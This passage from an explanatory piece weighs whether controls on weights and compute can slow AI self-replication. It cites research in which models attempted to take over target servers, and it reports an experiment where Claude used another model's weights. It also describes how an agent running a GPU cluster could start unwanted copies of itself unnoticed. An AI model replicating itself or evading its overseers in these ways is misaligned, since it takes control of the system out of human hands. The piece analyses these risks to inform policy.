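There is still a reasonable case for controlling weights and computing, because the models that anyone can copy today are fairly weak. Qwen3.6-27B often failed to take over Air and colleagues' deliberately easy target, while Opus 4.6 almost always succeeded. On the more realistic networks in *AgentCyberRange*, the best of the six systems solved only a minority of the tasks. The models most likely to get into well-defended servers, avoid detection and recover from setbacks are still mostly closed, and a leading model would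 have to steal or recreate its own weights before it could spread. The largest models might also need specialised hardware that few organisations have.

Machines are scarce as well. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have suitable graphics processors. Renting A100s for a thousand copies, at one to two dollars an hour each, would cost between $24,000 and $48,000 a day, and the cloud company would probably want to know who was paying.

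Better protection for closed weights delays replication by the most capable models, but for how long is uncertain, perhaps months and perhaps longer. On Air and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-27B had matched GPT-5.4 within about two months of GPT-5.4's release, but its success rate was less than half that of Opus 4.6. The researchers expect smaller models to keep improving, and note that a closed model might get around its size by distilling itself into a smaller one or by using another model's weights, as Claude did in their experiment.

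The scarcity of machines also matters least where companies already run agents. An agent that manages a cluster of graphics processors doesn't have to find or pay for one elsewhere, and its first unwanted copy may stay on the company's own machines. Export licences and customer checks wouldn't apply to that copy, so the company would have to notice it among the copies it meant to start.
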